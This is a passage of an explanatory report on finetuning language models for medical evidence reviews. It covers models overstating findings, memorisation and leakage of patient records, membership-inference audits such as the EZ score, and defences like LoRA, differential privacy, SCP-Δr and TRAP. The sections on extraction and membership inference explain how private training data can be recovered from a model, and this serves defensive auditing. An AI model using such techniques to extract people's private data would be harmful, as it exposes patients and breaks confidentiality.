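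Revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper, so these results don't show that models have stopped overgeneralising. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they haven't. They gave 14 general models sections of clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions, requiring an exact quotation for each claim. Depending on the model, about 2% to 11% of the claims with exact quotations were stronger or broader than the quotation, or turned an association into a cause.

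An AI judge counted these claims, and another part of the guideline may have supported some of them. Guidelines also consist largely of general recommendations, which a model has less room to broaden. The rates therefore can't be compared with the 26–73% from 2025.

### Would finetuning on careful reviews cure it?

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training causes much of the problem. Models may learn broad claims from scientific papers, and the people who rate answers during finetuning may prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable. If so, further training on careful reviews might stop models overstating findings.

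The mechanism is plausible. Suppose 100 training summaries describe similar trials, 80 with "shortens" and 20 with "shortened". If these are the only two options and p is the probability of "shortens", training tries to make this as large as possible:

80 log p + 20 log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 0.8, so the model learns to use each wording about as often as it appears in the training summaries. If the proportions were reversed, the model would learn to prefer the past tense.

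The effect on the output also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so a wording used in 80% of the training summaries would appear every time. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, possibly because the careful wording was usually more probable. Lowering the temperature might not have this benefit in a model finetuned on overstated summaries.

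Abstracts are the obvious summaries to train on because they are plentiful and usually free to read, but models may also learn to overstate findings from them. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open general model to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in each part of a paper. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section. A model trained to turn full papers into their abstracts would therefore often learn to strengthen the claim. For trials like D, which failed on their main outcome, about half or more of the abstracts could contain spin.

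Summaries written by another model carry a similar risk. After a plain request to summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generalised conclusion in its summaries of 41. At that rate, GPT-4's summaries of the 17 student-dashboard papers would have broadened the conclusions of three or four papers before finetuning began.

Filtering the training summaries for suspicious words would catch only some overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a way to score exaggeration in scientific papers, found that words such as "will" and "completely" were more common in more overstated claims, but words such as "show" and "demonstrate" were slightly less common.

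Careful reviews would be better training material, but a model could copy their tone without learning when caution is justified. If 80 of 100 training reviews call the evidence uncertain, a model can match them by calling most evidence uncertain, whatever the trials found. It would often be right about trial D but wrong about a large, well-run trial with a clear result. To learn when to be cautious, it needs examples that pair each conclusion with the details behind it, such as the sample size, the missing data and the main outcome.

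Some indirect evidence suggests that finetuning can help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method by Eikema and colleagues that made models' hedging match their uncertainty more closely. Finetuning has also worked for detecting switched outcomes, a form of spin in which authors report a different main outcome from the one they planned. This requires telling whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Ajdovec and colleagues' best combination of prompted models scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Earlier researchers had scored 0.87 to 0.90 by finetuning BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, but their data included duplicates, which made the test easier.

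General medical training has been less useful. Ajdovec and colleagues compared Mistral with BioMistral, a version further pretrained on medical papers. BioMistral scored higher than Mistral with a simple prompt (0.73 against 0.69) but lower with a more detailed one (0.71 against 0.74). Like the disappointing biomedical models in the spin experiment, BioMistral was trained on ordinary papers, including any spin they contained. These results are evidence against training on the medical literature in bulk, but they don't test training on careful reviews.

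A direct test would be to finetune one copy of a model on careful review summaries and another on the abstracts of the same studies. Both would then summarise new trials, some with strong results and some with weak ones. Researchers would need to count needless caution as well as overstatement, because a model that hedged every claim would otherwise get a perfect score.

Until someone runs that test, a team can check the draft directly. The automated review system in *meta-pipe* (2026) scans its own drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming, including claims that go beyond the patients studied and recommendations that don't mention the quality of the evidence. Such a scan should flag "Doctors should offer tavoxine". It would be more likely to miss "migraine days also favoured the drug", which is true and misleads only readers who don't know how small the difference was.

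## How much personal and confidential text do finetuned models reveal?

How much a finetuned model reveals depends on the kind of text it was trained on, the training method and what the person questioning it already knows. In experiments, medical models copied very little from published papers but a good deal from hospital notes. Nobody appears to have measured how much models finetuned to review research evidence reveal, so the evidence comes from medical models and from general models finetuned on news, paper abstracts and other ordinary text.

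### The sensitive text in a review

Most of what reviewers read is public and impersonal, but a review may also draw on five kinds of sensitive text.

| Text | What it contains | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | A published account of one patient | Who the patient is, as with the church organist whose liver failed |
| Individual participant data | A trial's records for each person who took part | A participant's illness or test results |
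| Clinical study report | A company's full account of a trial, written for regulators | Unpublished results, or the story of a patient with a serious side effect |
| Unpublished manuscript | Findings that the authors shared in confidence | The findings, before the authors are ready to publish |
| Company submission | Evidence a manufacturer gives to the body that decides whether to pay for a drug | A confidential price or sales forecast |

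A model that repeats a case report does harm by putting a patient's details in front of new readers who have no use for them, even though anyone can already read the report.

A model can leak such text by reproducing it verbatim, as when the tavoxine model outputs a sentence from the organist's case report. It can also disclose a personal fact in different words. If the model writes that "a church musician with a clotting problem" had liver failure, it has identified the organist without copying any text.

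Membership inference, which tests whether a given document was in a model's training data, can reveal private information even if the model never outputs any. If a team trains a model on the records of a trial that enrolled only people with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV.

Each of these needs its own test, because a search for copied sentences would miss the church musician and would count a copied copyright notice as a leak.

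### Copying from guidelines, papers and hospital notes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), a Yale-led team, made the broadest measurements of copying in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They gave medical models the first 50 tokens of documents from the models' training data and let them continue for up to 500 tokens. A continuation counted as a match if it contained at least 30 consecutive tokens, a little over 20 words, identical to the original. They ran the same test on the general models that the medical ones were built from.

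Two of the medical models, Meditron and Me-LLaMA, were versions of Llama 2 after continued pretraining on medical text.

| Training text | Medical model | Matches | Matches for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | Meditron-7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Full-text papers | Meditron-7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| Hospital notes | Me-LLaMA-13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |

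Continued pretraining greatly increased the copying of hospital notes but barely changed the copying of papers. The comparison for the notes is slightly unfair, because Me-LLaMA-13B has nearly twice as many parameters as the Llama 2 model tested, and larger models copy more. Meditron-70B, for example, matched 21.78% of the guidelines and 0.41% of the full-text papers. But the difference in size can't plausibly explain the jump from 0.10% to 15.32% for the notes.

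Li, Qian and colleagues suspect that medical models copy more than general models do because medical texts are so similar to each other. Thousands of hospital notes follow the same few patterns, whereas a general model learns from web pages, news and many other kinds of text.

### Beneficial, uninformative and harmful memorisation

Memorisation isn't always harmful, and Li, Qian and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Beneficial memorisation is accurate recall of medical knowledge, such as the criteria for a diagnosis. Uninformative memorisation is repetition of stock text, such as disclaimers and section headings. Harmful memorisation is recall of private patient information or of content specific to one dataset, such as the answer options of an exam question.

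The researchers read 800 of Meditron-7B's copied passages, half of them from guidelines. They found 118 with information about drugs, 39 about patient care and 28 about biomedical concepts. Another 192, nearly half of the guideline passages, were the same disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc. The 10.48% in the table therefore overstates how much medical content the model had stored.

A review team may want a lot of beneficial memorisation, as in the student-dashboard experiment. A high copying rate therefore can't be used to measure harm until somebody has checked what the model copied.

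For the same reason, a team shouldn't report a single copying rate for published papers and patient records combined. If its training set had 9,900 papers and 100 hospital notes, and the model copied from them at the rates in the table, it would copy from about 25 papers and 15 notes, or 0.4% of all the documents. The team could truthfully report that 99.6% of its documents showed no copying, although the model had copied from 15% of the hospital notes. This example is only illustrative because the two rates come from different models, but any average over such a mixture would hide the same problem.

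A finetuned model could still reveal text from case reports, despite the low rate for papers. That rate is an average for a model trained on 4.9 million full-text papers, whereas a review team might train on a few thousand papers and go through them many times.

### Finetuning on 10,000 patient records

In another experiment, the Yale-led team used LoRA to finetune Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a general model, on the records of 10,000 hospital patients so that it would suggest diagnoses. The model's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6% before finetuning.

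Finetuning also made the model copy more. Given the first 50 tokens of a record it had trained on, the finetuned model produced a 30-token match 2.29% of the time, up from zero before finetuning. Given the first 500 tokens, it did so 28.17% of the time, up from 7.24%. The original model had presumably never seen these private records, so its 7.24% must come largely from stock phrases and from repeating the opening it was given. About 7 percentage points of the finetuned model's 28.17% may likewise not come from memorization.

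The researchers then looked for protected health information, the details that US privacy law treats as identifying a patient. Software searched the model's 10,000 outputs, and people checked each item it found against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The model didn't necessarily expose 3,192 patients, because one output can contain several items, an age alone rarely identifies anybody, and some of the names are doctors'. The count also covers only the finetuned model, so it doesn't show how many items the original model would have produced by guessing an age or repeating a date from its input. But even if most of the items were harmless, several hundred names would be alarming in a model that a team planned to share.

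The records still contained names and other identifiers, which hospitals normally remove before such training. Removing them may not be enough, however. People who read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, along with 98 other details that they considered sensitive, such as a history of drug use. About a third of those 98 details only stated who had provided the medical history, such as "the daughter", which reveals little by itself.

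Teams can't avoid the problem just by stopping training early. Med-Llama-3, a medical model finetuned on the same records, was already copying substantially more by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Between the seventh pass and the tenth, the rate of 30-token matches rose from 7.53% to 11.61%, and accuracy fell.

### Answers can leak without long copied passages

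Review teams often finetune on questions and answers, which are shorter than papers or hospital notes. The Yale-led team tested this format with multiple-choice medical exams. They removed one option from each question in the training set and asked the model to supply another.

On one exam, Med-Llama-3 reproduced the missing option exactly 15.02% of the time, compared with 6.45% for the general model, Llama 3. Their rates of 30-token matches were similar, at 4.20% for Med-Llama-3 and 3.10% for Llama 3. Researchers who checked only for long copied passages would have concluded that finetuning had little effect.

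The training settings also mattered. The developers' released version of PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model, matched 30 tokens in 18.20% of the questions. When the Yale-led team finetuned the same model on the same questions, the figure was 3.00%. The team suspects the developers trained their version for too long.

Much of what a model has memorised remains after later finetuning. The team compared Meditron-7B before and after it was finetuned on exam questions, using openings from the guidelines in its earlier training. Of the passages that at least one version copied, both copied 87% when the opening was 500 tokens long and 72% when it was 50 tokens long. A review team that starts from a medical model therefore inherits much of what that model memorised, which may include patient records.

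### Facts about a particular patient

A more realistic test measures what an outsider could learn about one person. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* with Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. They further pretrained it on 378,035 notes from family doctors, covering 26,948 patients, in three passes over the data.

The researchers varied how much the questioner knew about the patient. At the lowest level, the questioner knew what an acquaintance might know, which was the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. The model then copied an average of 4.8% of its output from the patient's notes. At a higher level, the questioner also had the details on an appointment reminder, which were the patient's name, date of birth, date of visit, doctor and practice, and 95.9% of the outputs contained at least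 one copied passage of 30 tokens or more. These passages came from nearly three different notes on average, so details of one visit led the model to reveal text from notes on other visits.

Another AI model then judged whether each output revealed a sensitive diagnosis, in any wording. The researchers report AUROC, which here is the chance that the output indicates the diagnosis more strongly for a random patient who has it than for one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The average AUROC over six diagnoses was 0.53 with public facts and 0.74 with appointment details. With appointment details, AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

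A model might also predict a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. Given appointment details, the model scored about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV on these patients. It had therefore learned something about the particular patients it trained on. When it was given only public facts, its scores were no different for patients in the training data.

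These results are a serious warning, but they are probably near the upper end of the risk. Every patient in the training set had at least one of the six diagnoses, the notes contained real names, and the researchers didn't train the model to follow instructions or refuse requests. The diagnosis scores also cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of them for abortion and for HIV.

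Ronaghi and colleagues also found that much of the copying was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms that a patient didn't have. Of the copied passages, 45% occurred in more than one patient's notes. However, 37.5% of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Doctors often paste text from one visit's note into the next, which makes memorisation more likely.

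The organist may not be safe from neighbours who know only an age and an occupation, because the format of the training text may matter. These notes open with the appointment details, so the model learned to continue from them. Case reports typically open with the patient's age and sex, and sometimes an occupation, so a model trained on them might continue from details a neighbour knows. Nobody seems to have tested this.

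Individual participant data usually come as tables, not prose. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work, and presents tests for models trained on structured patient records. The tests are also meant to distinguish harmful memorisation from what a model can infer from general patterns.

### Names that the model only reads

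In many review tasks, personal details appear in the text that a model reads but not in the answer it should give. For example, a model that extracts side effects from a clinical study report does not need to output a patient's name. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with German hospital records. They used a form of LoRA to finetune general models on 2,553 pathology reports and, separately, on 26,306 discharge summaries.

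The researchers gave each model the text just before a name and checked whether it produced that name. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, recovered no names from the pathology reports and one from the discharge summaries, the same as before finetuning. Among larger models, the number of correct names sometimes rose and sometimes fell after finetuning. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters recovered 51 before finetuning and 40 afterwards.

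The original models had presumably never seen these private records, so they probably answered correctly by guessing or by repeating a name from earlier in the text. Without that comparison, readers would have counted all 40 names as leaks.

Finetuning raised the probability that the small Llama model gave to the true names in the discharge summaries, even where another word remained more likely. It also changed how many different names from the records appeared in the wrong place. That number rose from 558 to 1,236 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but fell from 1,002 to 310 in one with 8 billion. A real patient's name in the wrong place reveals less than one attached to the right illness, though it could still show that the person had been treated at that hospital.

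The number of times a name appeared in the discharge summaries did not reliably predict how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the task matter more, because the model rarely learned the names in document headers even though these were among the most frequent.

### Is it memory or a good guess?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge reports of leaked personal details. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, they argue that many apparent leaks are guesses based on cues in the prompt. They measured the cue as the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the private item, divided by the length of the item. For example, if a prompt includes a ten-digit fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last digit, the cue is 0.9, and a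 model can get the phone number right without having memorised it.

Researchers tested three general models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

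The models could also complete email addresses that weren't in their training data if the cues were strong enough. When a prompt gave only a person's name and asked for their email address, about 80% of the correct answers were addresses at large public providers, mainly Gmail, and they usually consisted of the person's name in a common format.

This is good evidence that earlier studies overcounted, but weaker evidence about finetuned models, which Luo and colleagues left out. Their models were trained on an enormous collection of web pages, whereas a finetuned model is trained several times on a small set of documents. The researchers also tested only email addresses and phone numbers, which follow a more regular format than a diagnosis does.

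Their argument weakens the Yale-led team's count of 3,192 items, because the team reported no comparison with the original model. It weakens the results on abortion and HIV much less, because the comparison with patients outside the training data already accounts for cues.

A finetuned model can reveal a patient's diagnosis by inferring it or by repeating memorized training text. If a reviewer's question mentions a patient on blood thinners and the model correctly infers a clotting disorder, the draft reveals as much about the patient as if the model had memorized the diagnosis. The team still needs to distinguish the two, because deleting the patient's case report from the training data and retraining would prevent only memorization.

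### The EZ score

Luo and colleagues also tried eight membership inference methods on their general models, and most did little better than guessing. Finetuned models are much easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) proposes an audit for them based on an Error Zone (EZ) score.

The audit compares the finetuned model with the original. Both models process the same passage, and at each token the auditor records how probable each model considered the token that actually came next. The audit then keeps only the positions where the finetuned model's first choice was wrong. Finetuning will have made the right token more probable at some of these positions and less probable at others. The score is:

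EZ = P / N

P is the sum of the increases in log probability, and N is the sum of the decreases, counted as a positive number. Suppose a passage has three wrong predictions. Finetuning raised the probability of the right token from 2% to 5% at the first position and from 10% to 15% at the second, and lowered it from 4% to 3% at the third. The changes in log probability are 0.92, 0.41 and −0.29, so the score, P / N, is (0.92 + 0.41) / 0.29, or about 4.6. The higher the score, the more likely the passage was in the training data.

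Signs of memorization can appear where a model's predictions are wrong, because training adjusts a prediction in proportion to its error. If the right token already has a probability of 0.95, training on the passage raises it with a strength of 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. If the probability is 0.02, the strength is 0.98. The passage therefore leaves its clearest mark at the tokens that were hard to predict, even if training didn't make the right token the model's first choice.

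In one test by Ilić and colleagues, the score had an AUROC of 0.895 with wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 with correctly predicted ones. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* and found a similar pattern, with the clearest signs of membership at tokens that the finetuned model predicted worse than the original did.

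### Full finetuning compared with LoRA

The auditor turns the score into a test by choosing a threshold that flags only 1% of passages that were not in the training data. The result is the share of training passages flagged at that threshold. Ilić and colleagues finetuned three general models on 10,000 news passages, once with full finetuning and once with LoRA.

| Model | Parameters | Caught after full finetuning | Caught after LoRA |
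|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA made a large difference in every model, though its advantage was smaller in larger models. For GPT-2, the result after LoRA was barely above the 1% that chance would catch.

The researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and three passes through the data for both LoRA and full finetuning. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate, so the LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. A team that raised the learning rate until LoRA worked as well as full finetuning might lose some of the protection.

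Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA reduced copying almost to zero in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models while the models still did well at their tasks. But they measured copied text, and a model that doesn't copy can still be open to membership inference. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.775 for membership inference on a model finetuned with cautious LoRA settings.

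LoRA didn't prevent copying in the Yale-led study either, where the finetuned models produced 30-token matches and patients' names. That team used a rank of 64, compared with 16 in the news experiment, but it is unclear whether rank matters much. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, finetuned models on texts about the side effects of drugs and found that higher ranks increased memorisation, though each increase had less effect. When Szep and colleagues increased the rank eightfold, their model produced a wider range of names but no more names in total.

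The results closest to a review's own material are those for PubMed abstracts, the summaries of medical papers. Here Ilić and colleagues tested four general models:

| Model | Parameters | Method | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | Full finetuning | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | LoRA | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 8 billion | LoRA | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | LoRA | 6.5% |

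With the same LoRA settings, the test found ten times as many abstracts in one model as in another. DeepSeek-8B revealed more than twice as much as the small, fully finetuned model and seven times as much as the larger Qwen3-14B. No model was finetuned both ways on these abstracts, so the table can't show how much LoRA helped. Because results vary this much between models, a team can't use the 17.6% from news text, or any other published figure, as an estimate for its own model.

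### What a flagged document means

The effect of a 1% false alarm rate depends on what share of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 documents, 100 of which were used for training. The test wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, or 9 documents. If the model was Llama-2 after full finetuning on news, the test also flags 99 of the 100 training documents, so about 92% of all flags are correct (99 out of 108). If the model was finetuned with LoRA instead, the test catches only about 18 of the 100, and about two-thirds of the flags are correct.

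So a flag is weaker evidence that a document was used for training when the model was finetuned with LoRA. The absence of a flag is hardly evidence that it wasn't, because the test on that model misses 82 of the 100 training documents. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents had been used for training, then even with the fully finetuned model, about half of the flagged documents would not be training documents.

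Review teams tend to train on small collections and go through them repeatedly, and both practices make the training documents easier to detect. In a LoRA model trained on encyclopedia text, the AUROC of the EZ score was 0.870 with 10,000 training passages and 0.724 with 250,000. In GPT-2-XL, fully finetuned on 1,000 news passages, the test detected 54.1% of them after one pass and 90.2% after three. The student-dashboard models were trained for 150 passes.

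This test lets someone who already has a passage tell whether the model was trained on it. The 99% for Llama-2 does not mean that they could recover 99% of the passages from the model. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate if the team shares the model itself.

Detecting that a published paper was in the training data usually does no harm, because the team ought to list its training papers anyway, and a reader could use the test to check that list. Detecting a clinical study report could show that the team trained on a document it had promised only to read. Correctly detecting a participant's record from the HIV trial is itself a privacy violation.

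## Can confidential material be protected and the model still be shared?

A review team can share a finetuned model without exposing confidential documents if it trains the model only on other material and uses a model on its own computers to read the confidential documents. Training on the documents and then trying to hide them is much riskier. Two defences published in 2026 cut leaks sharply in experiments on general models, but they could also hide the trial results that a review model is meant to learn.

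Susnjak argues that sharing finetuned models would save repeated work and open advanced research to more people. Some of the most sensitive material is also the most useful. Individual participant data, for example, let reviewers check whether a drug works differently in older patients, which a trial's published averages may not show.

However, anyone who downloads a model can run tests like the EZ audit on it as often as they like, and the team won't see these attempts. If somebody later invents a better attack, the team can't recall the downloaded copies.

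### Three arrangements

A team can send its documents to an outside provider's model, use a local model that nobody else can access, or publish a model trained on the documents.

| Arrangement | Who can read the documents | Who can question the model | Can the team end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside provider | The team, and the provider as far as the contract allows | The team, and other customers if the provider trains on the documents | Partly, because the provider has to delete its own copies |
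| Local model | The team | The team | Yes |
| Published model | The team, though anyone can search the model for traces of them | Anyone, without limit | No |

When a team uses an outside provider, protection depends largely on the contract. Some providers may store uploaded text, send it abroad or train on it, according to law firm Stephenson Harwood's briefing *Confidential information, NDAs and AI*. Another firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, advises in *Loss of confidentiality in the information used as the Prompt* having a contract that restricts the provider from reusing or disclosing what it receives. For patient information, a team must also deal properly with ethical approval, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Potential Roles of Large Language Models in the Production of Systematic Reviews*.

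As a compromise between keeping the model local and publishing it, the team can host the model on its own server and let outsiders query it through a web page. The team can then limit the number of queries, keep a record of them and switch the model off.

### Cleaning the training data

The most common defence is to remove identifiers. Software looks for names, addresses, dates and record numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with neutral labels. This has little effect on the review, which doesn't need patients' names. But software misses some identifiers, as it did in the Yale-led study. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) also cites research in which attackers used the surrounding text to reconstruct deleted details with high accuracy.

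Removing duplicates gives the model fewer chances to memorise a passage. This takes little effort, but a search for identical text will miss a journal article, a conference abstract and a study report that describe the same patient in different words. Removing duplicates also conflicts with training methods that repeat facts on purpose, such as the student-dashboard experiment's use of eleven wordings for each question.

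Excluding a sensitive document from the training data is the surest way to protect it, provided the original model was never trained on it either. The team must also exclude anything made from the document, such as summaries and question-answer pairs. Excluding this material leaves another gap in the training data.

### Why deleting a name may not hide a patient

The case report on the church organist didn't name the patient. If the clotting disorder affects one person in 50,000, a country of 10 million has about 200 people with it. If one in 80 of them is 41 years old, that leaves two or three people, and only one of those is likely to be a church organist, so the patient could be identified without a name or even a town.

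The team could delete the occupation and change "41" to "in their 40s", which would leave about 25 people who match the description. It can't delete the disorder so easily, because the disorder may explain why the patient's liver failed. A neighbour who knows about the illness could still recognise the story. When a patient has a very rare disease, the fact that identifies them may also be the clinically useful one, so the safest choice is to leave the report out of the training data.

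### Limiting what the model learns

Other defences change the training itself. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss. If it skips every fourth token, for example, the model is never trained to predict those tokens, so it will probably make mistakes when reproducing a long passage. The same tokens have to be skipped on every pass, or the model would learn them later. This makes verbatim copying less likely, but a diagnosis may be only two or three tokens long and fall entirely between skipped tokens, so the model could still learn it.

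Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that no single example can change the model much. In the usual version, the training algorithm calculates a separate adjustment for each example, shrinks any adjustment above a set size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise.

The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce:

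P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) bounds the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If a membership test wrongly flags 1% of the documents that were not in the training data, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of those that were, ignoring δ. This limit is 2.7% when ε is 1 and about 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the test.

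The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one question-answer pair and a patient appears in eleven pairs, the exponent for that patient is 11ε. When ε is 1, the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to about 60,000. A team that wants to protect a patient or a report therefore has to treat everything about that patient or report as one record.

The main drawback of differential privacy is that it makes the model less useful. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only after losing most of the gains from finetuning. Small collections make this harder, because noise strong enough to hide one report among 45 also degrades what the model learns from the other 44.

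### Two defences from 2026

Segal and colleagues published a defence called SCP-Δr in February 2026, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues published another, TRAP, in September. Both defences split the training data in half and compare models trained on different halves. Something both models have learned is probably common knowledge in the field, while something only one has learned may come from a single document.

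SCP-Δr finetunes one copy of a general model on each half and combines the two copies when they generate text. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It turns each model's probabilities into scores by dividing them by that model's typical probability (the geometric mean over all tokens). It does this for both copies and for the original model.
2. For each copy, it keeps the scores of the ten tokens that reflect the most important changes from finetuning. It resets the other scores, nearly 32,000 of them, to match the original model's.
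3. For each token, it takes the lower of the two copies' scores, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To see why the first step matters, suppose the next token is the last digit of a confidential figure. The copy trained on the report gives the right digit a probability of 91% and each of the other nine 1%. The second copy, which wasn't trained on the report, gives every digit 10%. Taking the lower of the two raw probabilities for each digit, then rescaling so they add up to 100%, would still give the right digit 53%. Using the scores from the first step instead lowers that to 15%, close to the 10% chance of guessing it.

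The guarantee limits how far the combined model's scores can rise above either copy's scores after the second step. This limit was a factor of 1.004 or less for 99% of the prompts tested. The corresponding figure for an older method that used raw probabilities was about 109,000, though the two methods measure the factor on different scales. So if one copy has never seen a secret, the combined model should usually be hardly more likely than that copy to reveal it.

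Segal and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, finetuned for 50 passes on invented names paired with ten-digit identity numbers. An attacker recovered the whole number for 73% of the names from an unprotected copy, but for fewer than 0.1% from the combined model. On new maths abstracts, the combined model predicted the next token correctly 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprotected copy. This comparison slightly favours the combined model, because the unprotected copy had trained on only half the data.

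Ordinary text was harder to protect. When the attacker supplied part of an abstract from the training data, the unprotected copy predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time and the combined model 46%. The unprotected copy scored 38% on abstracts it had never trained on, so some memorisation was still detectable in the combined model.

The guarantee assumes that at least one copy never trained on the secret in any form. A team would have to put a confidential study report, the company's submission about the same trial and any related questions and answers into the same half of the training data. The bigger problem for sharing is that the protection comes from combining the two copies, so anyone who downloaded them could directly question the one trained on the secret. SCP-Δr therefore suits a model that outsiders reach through a web page, but not one they download.

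TRAP builds its protection into the finished model, so a team could publish it as an ordinary file. The developers first train a reference model on one half of the data. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half, and for each token they try to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log p + w × max(0, log p − log r)

Here p is the probability from the model in training, r is the probability from the reference model, and w is the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary training, and the second is the penalty, which applies only when p is higher than r. Suppose the next token is the organist's town, with p at 5% and r at 1%. If w is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the first term's push to make the town more probable, and if w is 0.5, it halves that push. The penalty applies without anyone having to mark the town as sensitive beforehand.

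Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested TRAP on general models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a test fairly close to the organist's situation, they took real clinical cases from published case reports, gave each patient an invented code and trained the models to make the diagnosis. Then they removed the case and tested whether a model could still link the code to the diagnosis. TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss in performance. Goldfish loss and most of the other alternatives barely reduced memorisation.

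They also hid 20 secrets among 2,000 training examples. An unprotected model memorised the secrets almost perfectly, even though the researchers stopped training it when its average performance on new examples was best. A team that watches only that average could easily miss a leak about one unusual patient. TRAP removed most of the memorisation here too.

TRAP has no formal guarantee, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. The finished model has also learned from only half the data, which is a drawback when the data are the trials in a review.

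Both defences have a more basic problem for PRISMA-DFLLM, which is meant to store studies' findings in the model. The number of withdrawals in tavoxine trial B may appear in only one paper, just as the organist's town appears in only one case report. Neither these defences nor differential privacy can distinguish the detail a reviewer needs from the one they don't. They are better suited to training a model in a skill, such as screening or judging risk of bias, because a skill depends on patterns that many documents share. Neither paper tested a model built for reviews, so it is unknown how many of the findings reviewers need would be lost.

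### When is a model anonymous under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data, such as patient records, cannot always be considered anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by questioning it, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data.

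A model with a low average leak rate still fails this test if the organist remains easy to identify. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. They should also consider that outsiders might obtain an internal model. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A filter that blocks answers containing private data may help against ordinary questions, but it doesn't stop someone who has the model itself from extracting the data.

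The opinion guides regulators and doesn't settle every question about medical data. The EDPB points out that the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and that information being online doesn't necessarily mean the patient made it public. Training on a published case report is therefore not automatically lawful. If a shared model still contains personal data, a team that adopts it should make an appropriate check that the model's developers used the data lawfully.

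The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled, in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR. Because this is only a proposal, a team has to check the text in force when it trains its model. The change would probably help little with a published model, because the recipients could include the organist's neighbours.

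### US health-privacy rules

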